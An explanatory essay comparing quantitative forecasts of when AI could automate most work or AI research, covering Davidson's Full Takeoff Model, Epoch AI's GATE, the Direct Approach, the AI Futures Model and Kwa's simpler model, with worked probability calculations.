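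A wide gap makes takeoff slower but can bring AGI sooner. If AGI takes 10^36 FLOP and the gap is 6 OOMs, AI that can do 20% of tasks takes only 10^30 FLOP, so it arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research and attract investment. If the gap is 2 OOMs, that AI takes 10^34 FLOP, and developers must reach that level with little help from AI. Davidson concluded that AGI was unlikely to arrive by 2060 only if the compute requirement was high and the gap was narrow.

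### Why the median moved from 2053 to 2043

Davidson gives a median date of 2053 for Cotra's model, a year later than the figure given earlier, and 2043 for the Full Takeoff Model. Both models use nearly the same distribution for the compute requirement. Davidson only added one order of magnitude for AGI and cut the probability of needing more compute than evolution from 10% to 4%. These changes have opposite effects on the date, so most of the ten-year difference comes from how quickly effective compute grows and how developers can use it.

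In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI speeds up research and economic growth before AGI arrives. This has the largest effect, bringing AGI forward by about six years. Faster growth in spending brings it forward by about two more. In Cotra's model, spending on a single training run grows at only 3% a year after it reaches around $200 billion, while in Davidson's it keeps doubling every three years until it nears 1% of world output.

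The third effect comes from inference compute. A model can often do better if it spends longer on a problem, for example by generating many answers and picking the best. OpenAI found that choosing among 100 solutions to a maths problem helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. By the time developers could train AGI in Davidson's best-guess scenario, they would have enough computing power to run about 10 trillion copies of it. They could instead train a weaker model earlier and let each copy spend longer on each problem. Davidson estimated that this could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by one to three OOMs. Including this effect brings the best-guess date forward by about five years. The three effects add up to more than ten years, but these estimates come from a single scenario rather than the simulations, and other features of the model delay AGI.

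The feedback has much less effect on the early dates, and both models give about a 10% chance of arrival by 2030. If AI needs 10^32 FLOP before it can do even a fifth of the work, its help can't make much difference in the next few years. The earliest arrivals must come mainly from simulations in which the compute requirement is low.

The model's web page gives slightly different medians, 2045 for AGI and 3.6 years for takeoff, without an explanation. Chance alone would typically make the median dates from two sets of 10,000 simulations differ by only a few months, so the later date probably reflects different settings or a different version of the program. The two-year difference hardly matters, because the middle 60% of the simulated dates run from 2032 to 2070.

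### How does GATE decide what to spend?

In the Full Takeoff Model, investors "wake up" when AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks. The labour and equipment that go into hardware research then grow by 17% a year instead of 4%. Davidson based such rates on past expansions, including defence and space research after the Second World War. He has called the model's omission of firms' incentives to invest a significant weakness.

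Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) introduced a newer, alternative model in which spending depends on what it would earn. The model's three modules turn money into effective compute, effective compute into automation, and automation into economic growth, which supplies more money.

In the compute module, money can buy chips or pay for research. Better algorithms improve every chip already installed, while better chip designs help only new purchases. The technical paper, also titled *GATE* (2025), gives hardware and software the same research equation. For software it is

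growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ,

where S is algorithmic efficiency, I is annual research spending, and θ is a constant that fits the equation to current progress. As S rises, the term with φ slows progress unless spending rises too. The exponent λ is only 0.14 by default, so doubling the research budget speeds up progress by about 10%. The ratio λ/φ plays the same part as Davidson's r and has almost the same values, 1.25 for software and 5.2 for hardware. GATE also sets ceilings. By default, algorithms can never become more than 10,000 times as efficient as they were in 2025.

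Chips become more expensive when the world tries to buy them quickly, because factories and specialised equipment take years to build. Economists call the extra expense an adjustment cost. With the default settings in Epoch AI's documentation, adding 10% to the existing stock of chips in a year raises their average cost by about a third. At 50% a year they cost nearly four times as much, and at 100% ten times as much. Ordinary capital such as buildings has lower adjustment costs. About 30% of the computing stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

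The automation module assumes that automating every task requires 10^36.5 effective FLOP, a figure based on Cotra's report. AI can do about 10% of tasks at the start, a share Epoch AI chose so that the model's spending on running AI matches actual spending. The share begins to rise at around 10^30.5 FLOP, and each tenfold increase in effective compute then adds about 15 percentage points. Extra inference compute can replace up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute, but it makes each task more expensive to run.

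"Digital workers" run on the compute left over from training. The number of workers on each task equals the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person. The compute needed ranges from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task, an estimate based on software that reads printed characters, to 10^24 for the hardest, an estimate based on the human brain.

The growth module adds digital workers to human workers on each automated task and combines all the tasks with the same kind of formula as Davidson's, with ρ at −0.65. It then combines total labour with capital:

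output = labour^0.65 × capital^0.35.

In the model, a single imaginary planner takes the place of separate firms and investors. The planner divides the world's output among consumption, chips, research and ordinary capital, and compute between training and running AI. It tries to maximize the value of a typical household's consumption over its whole future, counting later consumption for less. By default, the planner knows that AI will eventually be able to do every task and how much compute that will take.

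### What GATE projects

Epoch AI reports that even with modest returns to research, the world economy could build up enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. During that transition, the economy would grow at two to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. Investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its share when the model came out. Much of that spending would come years before the AI produced any revenue.

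Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires about 50–70%. The calculated optimal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, while actual spending on compute in 2024 was around $200 billion. The optimal figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and automating all of that work even one year sooner would be worth an enormous sum.

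Epoch AI describes these results as conditional on the model's assumptions and says they aren't its forecasts. Potlogea and Ho consider the default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They also tested three optional settings that make the model more cautious:

- AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, and so do less of it.
- Investors think that AI may never be able to do more than 30% of tasks.
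- Workers whose tasks AI takes over can't move to other work.

With all three switched on, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it passes 30% around full automation. The first two together reduce initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above the actual level.

Potlogea and Ho conclude that the world may be investing too little in AI, though they allow that investors may know something the model leaves out. If the planner spends a hundred times more than real investors did, effective compute rises too early, and the two-decade projection is better understood as what the world could do if it made automation a priority. The projection also doesn't independently support Cotra's or Davidson's dates, because its compute requirement comes from Cotra's report.

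### What reviewers doubted

The economist who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI recommended publication and praised its treatment of hardware and software. The reviewer's main doubt was about ρ, which stays constant throughout the simulation, although AI's relation to human work could change as AI improves. AI might at first make experienced staff more valuable by doing routine tasks for them, then later supervise or replace them. The reviewer thought that letting ρ change could alter many of the model's conclusions. The reviewer also asked for a clearer account of how inference can replace training, and for more attention to new tasks that automation might create, such as taking part in trials of AI-developed drugs.

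In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about GATE, two other economists, Benzell and Fradkin (2025), put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. Such growth would have to reach nearly every sector within two years, including mining and cleaning by hand. When they entered the most pessimistic requirement GATE accepts, 10^41 FLOP, the model still projected world growth of 10% a year by around 2030. They argued that a scenario tool should allow for the possibility that growth doesn't take off.

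They found little justification for the curve that turns compute into automation, although the rest of the model depends on it. When they reduced the effective FLOP gap from 55% to 40% of the distance between current training runs and full automation, the surge in growth moved back by a year. They also objected that the model gives every pair of tasks the same ρ, which means that trimming hedges and driving buses can replace each other as well as any other two tasks can. Benzell thought the single planner unrealistic because competing laboratories duplicate each other's training runs, but dividing training compute among five laboratories might delay the results by only about a year.

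Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper from the perspective of AI forecasting and has little background in economics, had the opposite complaint. GATE's fast scenario, at the 95th percentile, was much slower than Greenblatt's median expectation. Greenblatt thinks the model effectively ignores the possibility that AI researchers become faster or better than human ones.

The economists' objections to growth in 2027 are convincing, and GATE's developers agree with them. The objections cast doubt on the model's early investment and speed of adjustment. They are less relevant to whether AI could do most tasks by the 2040s, which depends more on the compute requirement. Greenblatt's point is more relevant to that date, because fast AI researchers could bring it forward without a boom in the wider economy.

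### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Both models assume that AI will eventually be able to do every task they include, given enough effective compute. Davidson's model includes only cognitive tasks and leaves the rest to machinery. GATE also includes physical work, and treats software as a perfect substitute for the person doing it. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI would need robots for much of this work and that the model omits them.

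In the meantime, people do the remaining tasks, which limits total output. Davidson assumes that workers move to those tasks immediately, which is also GATE's default. If AI can do half of the tasks and its supply is unlimited, total labour input rises at most eightfold with Davidson's ρ and nearly sixfold with GATE's. If workers can't change tasks, GATE's limit is about threefold. With capital unchanged, a sixfold rise in labour only triples output, so output also depends heavily on how quickly the world can build machinery.

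GATE can also represent a world in which AI can never do some tasks. Epoch AI says that if the limit is, say, 80% of tasks, the simulation looks much the same until AI reaches it. By the formula above, the labour input could still grow about sixtyfold before the remaining 20% of tasks stopped further growth. Neither model creates new tasks for people as AI takes over old ones.

The models differ most in how they treat research. In Davidson's model, AI takes over research tasks directly, so the laboratory tasks it can't yet do limit how much it speeds up its own development. In GATE, progress depends on how much money goes into research, and automation speeds it up mainly by making the world richer. Potlogea and Ho accept that GATE therefore can't represent AI systems rapidly improving their own software while the rest of the economy grows at a normal rate.

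## Can the compute requirement be estimated without the brain?

Because Davidson's model and GATE rely on Cotra's compute requirement, an error in its biological comparisons affects all three forecasts. Since 2023, other forecasters have tried to estimate the requirement from measurements of AI systems. The first attempt used how accurately language models predict text. Later ones used the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, or how much AI speeds up software engineers.

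### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the first alternative, which they named the Direct Approach. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), they objected that Cotra's estimates spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude and applied only to human-level AI, so nobody could check the method against existing, weaker systems.

One approach assumes that a model is competent at a task if its work can't be told apart from that of competent humans. If an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the model must be able to do whatever writing such papers takes, because any weakness would help the expert spot it. The measure of ability, called k-performance, is the amount of output a judge needs to see before reliably spotting the model. For example, a chess program might play 250 moves, on average, before a grandmaster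 can tell that it isn't another grandmaster. Hardly any games last that long, so the program probably plays at least as well as a grandmaster.

To connect k-performance with compute, Barnett and Besiroglu used a scaling law. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its loss measures how far off the predictions are. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula to the losses of more than 400 models:

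loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that would remain after unlimited training, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Their sum is the gap between the model's text and human text, and roughly the evidence an average token gives a judge.

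Imagine an ideal judge who knows how likely the model and a human would each be to write any given text. The judge starts at even odds and reads until 90% sure of the source. That takes about 1.8 units of evidence on average, measured in natural logarithms. Human judges need more text, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the result by a slowdown factor:

k ≈ slowdown × 1.8 / (loss − E).

Epoch AI estimates that a typical scientific paper has 5,600 tokens and that human judges need about 53 times as many tokens as the ideal judge to identify a model's text. To pass for a scientist over a whole paper, a model must therefore go undetected by the ideal judge for about 106 tokens, which requires a gap of about 0.017. By the same law, the gap is 0.24 for DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla, which took about 6×10^23 FLOP to train. Halving the gap takes roughly 90 times as much compute. Going from 0.24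 to 0.017 takes almost four halvings, so training such a model would take about 2×10^31 FLOP.

Barnett and Besiroglu present this as an upper bound because an AI can be good at a task without being indistinguishable from a human doing it. A Go program can beat every human player and still be easy to recognize as a machine. Similarly, AI might automate science with methods no scientist would use before it could imitate a scientist well. The bound is soft because it holds only if the scaling law continues over many more orders of magnitude. Barnett's blog post introducing the method, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, gave 10^40 FLOP as a reasonable hard upper bound and 10^30 to 10^35 as a central estimate. A reader who entered the two ends of that central range into Davidson's model got dates of 2029 and 2044.

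Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* turns the requirement into a forecast. Because an upper bound should lie above the true value, the model moves each estimate closer to 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run at the time, so that a bound of 10^32 becomes 10^30. The model then compares the requirement with projected effective compute, much as Cotra did.

The results changed a lot as Epoch AI revised the program. An early version gave a median arrival year of 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, a comparison with tournament forecasts. The latest published table gives a median of 2029, with a 57% chance of arrival by 2030 and 85% by 2050. One revision raised the assumed annual growth in training spending from 34–91% to 146–246%. Epoch AI cautions that the output isn't its researchers' overall view, and Barnett thought the method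 would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI.

### How much depends on the judge

The least certain inputs are the slowdown factor and the length of text over which the model must pass for human. Epoch AI polled its own staff for both, because it had no reliable data on how quickly trained judges recognize a model's writing. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring this with an experiment in which volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure whether a human or a model wrote it.

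The compute requirement is very sensitive to errors in these guesses. It rises by about 6.5 orders of magnitude if the model must pass for human over ten times as much text, and by the same amount if human judges are ten times faster than assumed. Epoch AI's 70% range for the slowdown, from about 10 to 290, alone corresponds to a range of more than nine orders of magnitude of compute. The Direct Approach therefore does little to narrow the uncertainty in Cotra's report.

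Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, a 2024 guide to the method, shows how the forecast date changes with the assumptions. The program gave a median of 2033 at the time. Requiring the model to pass for human over ten times as much text moved the median to 2057, and assuming that human judges are only two to five times slower than the ideal moved it to 2076.

Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, liked the approach but doubted that a human judge is simply a slow version of the ideal one. Judges who know they are slow could correct for it, and judges may also misread some of the evidence. A model might write convincingly most of the time but occasionally make an obvious mistake, as image generators did with hands.

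The scaling law is also less certain than the calculation requires. Epoch AI refitted it in 2024 using data reconstructed from DeepMind's graphs, and the estimate of E rose from 1.69 to 1.82, an increase about eight times as large as the 0.017 gap that the model has to reach in the example above. When Convergence Analysis entered the new constants into another version of Epoch AI's code, the median requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044.

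### Extrapolating from coding tasks

The AI Futures Model starts with a narrower target, the Automated Coder, for which there is more direct evidence. The original version used METR's time horizon, which is the time humans need for the coding tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate. The forecaster estimates how the time horizon grows with effective compute, guesses what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and calculates the effective compute at which the trend reaches it. A simulation of AI research and chip supply then gives the date when effective compute reaches that level.

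Kokotajlo first guessed that an Automated Coder would need to complete three-year tasks with an 80% success rate. AI Futures Project reports that he lowered this to one year in April 2026 because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower threshold takes about 1.6 fewer doublings of the time horizon to reach, which saves roughly six months at his revised estimate of four months per doubling.

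The date is even more sensitive to whether later doublings take less time than earlier ones. Suppose ten doublings remain and the next one takes four months. If they all take four months, the total is 40 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is 26 months, and if each takes 10% more, it is 64. One reason to expect acceleration is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. But a forecaster can't infer from this when the acceleration would begin or how strong it would be.

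METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note by Thomas Kwa, criticizes the AI Futures Model for its sensitivity to how quickly doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder. Changing only that parameter could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspected that the time horizon was too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the parameter well.

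### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Kwa built an alternative with eight. It forecasts when AI will be able to do 99% of AI research and development, without treating coding and research taste as separate skills. Instead of a time horizon, it uses the share f of research tasks that AI can do:

f = 1 / (1 + (H / effective compute)^v).

H is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v determines how quickly the share rises from there. Kwa estimated that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026. If v is near the middle of Kwa's range, going from 50% to 73% takes about 16 times more effective compute. If the share was 40% in January 2026, reaching 99% takes five 16-fold increases, or roughly a million times that month's effective compute. At the two ends of the range for v, the figure is about 1,800 times or a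 billion times. These estimates still span six orders of magnitude, though that is much less than the 28 in Cotra's report, which had a broader target.

Effective compute at first grows about 13-fold a year, with software improving fivefold and compute growing 2.6-fold. A millionfold increase would take about five and a half years at a constant pace, but the pace changes as AI takes over research:

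growth of S per year = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β).

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers and C is compute. Dividing L by 1 − f accounts for people moving to the tasks that AI can't yet do, as in Davidson's model. The exponents α and ζ determine how much adding people and compute helps, and a higher β means further improvements are harder to find. Kwa also assumed that growth in staff and compute would slow after 2029.

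The median date for more than 99% automation is late 2032, although the note later gives mid-2032. In most simulations, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times higher. Kwa made three assumptions to keep the forecast cautious: AI never does quite all of the research, extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another, and capability doesn't grow faster and faster with each increase in effective compute. A fourth assumption, that researchers can always make further progress by adding compute, makes the forecast somewhat earlier.

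The date depends mainly on v and β. Even with β at 0.9, close to its maximum of 1, Kwa got a date of 2034. The date moves past 2036 only if β is high and automation also rises slowly. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before then, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and based its inputs on educated guesses, drawn from similar models and asking around. Kwa also thought testing the model against earlier years probably wasn't feasible, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. The result does show that dates in the early 2030s don't depend on the AI Futures Model's many details. But both models assume a smooth relationship between effective compute and automation, and both would be wrong if the last few tasks were unusually hard.

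### Why the AI Futures Model now uses coding uplift

Kwa had suggested uplift, the factor by which AI speeds people up, as a better measure than time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) adopted it in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They wrote that it was unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite time horizon would be equivalent to an Automated Coder. They added two ways to set the requirement, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue.

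The revenue method relates a leading AI company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, about a year of progress at the current rate. The forecasters extend this relationship, allowing for slower growth, to guess a company's annual revenue when it first has an Automated Coder. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute the company uses to serve customers.

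A simple version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI currently makes engineers at leading AI companies twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so uplift minus 1 measures the speed that AI adds. This has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, that is about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

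The table shows what happens when one of these inputs changes and the others stay the same.

| Input | Months from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
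| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 10 months | 42 | March 2030 |

The estimate of 1.2 for current uplift is the top of the range in a METR study, and the estimate of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. These figures imply very different contributions from AI, but the dates they lead to are only 20 months apart. The doubling time matters more, because the whole wait is proportional to it. The full model's median uplift for an Automated Coder is 32. Lifland and colleagues reduced this to 20 because the full model leaves out the possibility that AIs complete coding tasks less efficiently than people would.

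They give uplift the most weight because the level of uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder is less uncertain than the equivalent time horizon or revenue, and because growth in uplift seems closer to exponential than growth in the time horizon. The main advantage of the time horizon is that it is easier to measure.

The full model divides coding into tasks of varying difficulty and calculates how much people and AIs can produce together. Current uplift and its growth rate determine how quickly AI takes over the tasks, given an assumption about how widely their difficulty varies. The model can then calculate the effective compute at which AIs can do all the tasks without people. It also allows the growth of effective compute to change over time, for example when AI speeds up research.

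A reader of the update questioned whether uplift can show that a company no longer needs engineers. If AI does 95% of the work almost instantly and people do the rest, the company may produce 20 times as much, but without people it produces nothing. The full model deals with this by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. Lifland and colleagues consider it unrealistic that people would always be better at some important ones. They are probably right about the long run, but any estimate of the uplift at which people are no longer needed is still a guess about tasks that AI can't yet do.

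All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs and the same simulation of effective compute produced the dates. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing inputs for the full one.

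### How the forecasts have moved

The forecasters use the model as a starting point and adjust its results by judgement. These are their own median dates for an Automated Coder, with the August ranges from a chart by Lifland and colleagues:

| Forecaster | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 10th to 90th percentile, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
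| Lifland | 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Halstead | none | none | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

The changes in April came mostly from new data on time horizons, which had grown faster than the group expected. In August, Kokotajlo compared events with *AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario. At about 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its probability of arrival by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

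Lifland and Kokotajlo disagree partly for reasons outside the model. In a comment published by AI Futures Project, Lifland guessed that the biggest was intuition, with Kokotajlo extrapolating from coding agents to 2027 or perhaps 2028 and Lifland expecting it to take longer. Kokotajlo's dates have also moved in both directions. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his median for AGI, a later milestone, went from 2027 in January 2025 to the end of 2029 that August.

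The August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it. Earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none, so the dates in the table may not be strictly comparable. The dates also concern only coding at an AI company, not work in the wider economy.

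In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI had caused a 1.7-fold acceleration. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by then.

All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

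The forecasters got one of their new dates, a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, by keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration. The median is later if the simulations must also match a smaller acceleration, 1.2-fold, in May 2026. This method relies on a small and unusual part of a model that had just made a large error, whose cause the forecasters couldn't establish. Their simpler extrapolations, which mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, avoid that problem but assume that very recent trends will continue.

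Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI research is speeding up but objects to the AI Futures Model treating the move from superhuman AI research to expert ability in everything else as one more research milestone. People who expect a longer wait between the two often argue that it depends on things like collecting data in other fields. METR's report gives them a reason to expect automated AI research sooner, but not a shorter wait after it, because the report has no evidence about those things.

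## Why do these models leave little probability for the next few years?

In every model described so far, AI arrives when effective compute reaches the requirement. The chance of arrival in a given year is therefore the probability that the requirement lies among the levels compute passes through during that year. As long as compute doesn't grow by too many OOMs at once,

chance of arrival in a year ≈ OOMs gained that year × probability per OOM at that level.

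The second factor is how much probability the forecaster puts on each order of magnitude (OOM) of compute. If compute grows by half an OOM in a year, and the forecaster puts 4% on the OOM it is passing through, the chance that automation arrives that year is about 2%.

Cotra's combined distribution covered 28 OOMs. If a forecaster spread 90% of the probability evenly over a range that wide and put the rest on higher levels, each OOM would get 3.2%. At 0.56 OOMs a year, compute grows by 2.8 OOMs in five years, so the probability of arrival in that time would be about 9%. A forecaster who is very unsure how much compute is required, and who expects compute to cover only a small part of the range, can therefore give a short timeline less than 10% without any particular evidence against early arrival.

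### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, the base-10 logarithm of the requirement follows a normal distribution with a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 5. The median requirement is then 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Kokotajlo, 2021) gives as roughly the median of Cotra's distribution. There is about a two-thirds chance that the requirement lies between 10^30 and 10^40 FLOP. The example assumes that the largest training run of 2020 used 10^23.5 FLOP, about as much as GPT-3's.

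The example uses two growth rates for effective compute from Astral Codex Ten. According to that source, Cotra and Davidson expected growth of 3.6-fold a year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude (OOMs), while the measured rate was 10.7-fold, or 1.03 OOMs. The slower rate fits Cotra's projection for the 2020s, in which the largest training run grows by about 4.5 OOMs over the decade and better algorithms add another 1 to 1.5.

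At the slower rate, the calculation for 2030 goes as follows:

1. Ten years of growth add 5.56 OOMs, so effective compute reaches 10^29.06 FLOP.
2. That is 5.94 OOMs below the mean, or 1.19 standard deviations. A normal distribution has 11.8% of its probability below that point.
3. The 2020 level is 2.3 standard deviations below the mean, with 1.1% of the probability below it. Developers had already reached those levels without producing such an AI, so the forecaster removes them.
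4. The chance of arrival by 2030 is (11.8 − 1.1) / (100 − 1.1), or about 11%.

The table repeats the calculation with one assumption changed at a time.

| Case | Compute in 2030, FLOP | Probability below that level | Probability below the 2020 level | Arrival by 2025 | Arrival by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10^29.1 | 11.8% | 1.1% | 3% | 11% |
| Growth of 10.7-fold a year | 10^33.8 | 40.5% | 1.1% | 9% | 40% |
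| Mean lowered to 32 | 10^29.1 | 27.8% | 4.5% | 9% | 24% |
| Standard deviation halved to 2.5 | 10^29.1 | 0.9% | almost 0 | 0.02% | 1% |
| Even chance of either growth rate | 10^29.1 or 10^33.8 | 11.8% or 40.5% | 1.1% | 6% | 25% |

In the starting case, half of the 11% falls in the last three years of the decade. The probability density is about 0.6% per OOM at the 2020 level, which gives a 0.3% chance of arrival in the first year. By 2030 the density is 3.9% per OOM, and the chance of arrival in a single year is about 2.2%. The bell curve peaks at 8% per OOM, so at the slower growth rate no single year can have more than about 4.4% of the original probability.

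### Distance, speed and spread

In the starting case, the median requirement is 11.5 OOMs above the 2020 level. Closing that gap takes almost 21 years at the slower rate, so less than half of it is closed by 2030. At the faster rate it takes about 11 years. The forecasters in the first two rows of the table agree exactly on how hard the AI is to train, but the second gives nearly four times the probability of arrival by 2030.

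A larger standard deviation, meaning more uncertainty about the requirement, raises the probability of early arrival, but only up to a point. A forecaster who is fairly sure that the requirement is near 10^35 gives about a 1% chance of arrival by 2030, while one who is much less sure gives 11%. Doubling the standard deviation to 10 raises the figure to about 17%. Widening it further lowers the figure again, because the extra probability goes mostly to levels that developers have already passed or to levels far beyond reach. With this median and the slower growth rate, no amount of uncertainty about the requirement makes arrival by 2030 likely.

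To help people judge where the median belongs, Kokotajlo imagined that computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016, so that projects that in fact used 10^23 FLOP could have used 10^35. He asked how likely it is that someone would have built transformative AI by the end of 2020. Cotra's distribution implies about 50%, and Kokotajlo's own answer was 90%. He estimated that an answer of 80% would make Cotra's median date about ten years earlier. In the worked example, moving the whole bell curve down until 80% of it lies below 10^35 raises the chance of arrival by 2030 from 11% to about 32%, even at the slower growth rate.

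Answering that question still doesn't determine the early probability, which also depends on how the probability is distributed within the twelve OOMs. Kokotajlo conceded this in the discussion of *Review of Fun with 12 OOMs of Compute*, but thought the first six OOMs should get about as much as the next six. Someone could instead put 80% on the whole range and only 20% on the first half. The bell curve in the starting case has similar proportions, with 13% in the first six OOMs and 41% in the next six. Dividing the same total evenly would put 27% in the first six. Compute grows by that much in about eleven years at the slower rate and in under six years at the faster one. Two people who agree on the median requirement can therefore differ by a factor of two in the probability they give to the next decade.

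Lowering the requirement also makes early automation more likely in the Full Takeoff Model. When Davidson used the distribution with a median of about 10^31 FLOP, the chance of full automation reached 10% at the start of 2027 instead of in 2029, and 20% by August 2028 instead of in 2032. So the model's probability of full automation by August 2028, about five years after publication, is either less than 10% or about 20%, depending on which requirement the user enters.

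### Does a fixed growth rate hide early arrivals?

Cotra used a distribution for the requirement but single values for the growth rates. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the model overconfident for this reason. Astral Codex Ten quotes his argument that the rates at which compute gets cheaper and algorithms improve should be distributions that change over time. Hobbhahn's own median for AGI ended up at 2030 or earlier. Scott Alexander adds that a formal sensitivity analysis might have shown how much depended on these inputs if they had been distributions.

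The last row of the table shows how using a single growth rate can understate the probability of early automation. A forecaster who thinks that 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold growth are equally likely should average the two results, 11% and 40%, and report 25%. Entering only the slower rate leaves out the faster case and gives 11%, less than half as much.

Most of that increase, however, comes from raising the expected growth rate, and very little comes from being unsure of it. If the forecaster enters a single rate halfway between the two, 0.79 OOMs a year, the chance by 2030 is 23%, only two points less than with the even mixture. Uncertainty about growth adds little here because the requirement is already so uncertain. It matters more when the requirement is better known. If the requirement has a standard deviation of 2.5, the single middle rate gives 8% and the mixture gives 16%, because almost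 all the early arrivals then depend on fast growth.

Davidson's results fit this, since simulations with random growth inputs gave about the same probability by 2030 as Cotra's fixed inputs. Hobbhahn was right that Cotra's forecast should have included a range of growth rates, but a range centred on the same slow values would have changed the probability for the early years only slightly. To change it more, the range would have had to give substantial probability to growth as fast as what actually followed.

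### Other brakes in the models

Cotra's cap on spending has no effect on the 2030 figure, because projected spending doesn't reach the cap of about $200 billion until around 2040. In 2030, the largest training run costs less than $6 billion. The low starting amount and the doubling time keep the probability of early dates low, and the cap mainly delays the later dates.

The Full Takeoff Model includes constraints that take effect sooner. Davidson estimated in 2023 that the largest training run could grow by three or four OOMs just by using a larger share of the world's chips. But that share starts to triple every year only after investors "wake up", and by 2030 it has only one or two OOMs left to grow. Hardware progress also responds slowly to new money, because it depends on cumulative research spending. If growth in annual spending rises from 5% to 17%, cumulative spending takes about eight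 years to reach a growth rate of 10%. A sudden investment boom therefore does little to improve chip design in the first few years.

Inference compute is rarely the bottleneck for full automation, but it is more of an obstacle in the cases that would otherwise give short timelines. Those cases are possible only if the training requirement is low, and the chips needed for a smaller training run can run fewer copies of the AI. If training took 10^28 effective FLOP over 100 days, the chips used would perform about 10^21 FLOP per second. Davidson assumes that running one AGI takes 10^16 FLOP per second with 2020 algorithms, so those chips could run about 100,000 copies. That would be a large research staff but a tiny part of the world's workforce. The rest of the world's chips could run many more, but Davidson warns that with a requirement below 10^28 FLOP there might be too few copies even to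 speed up AI research much.

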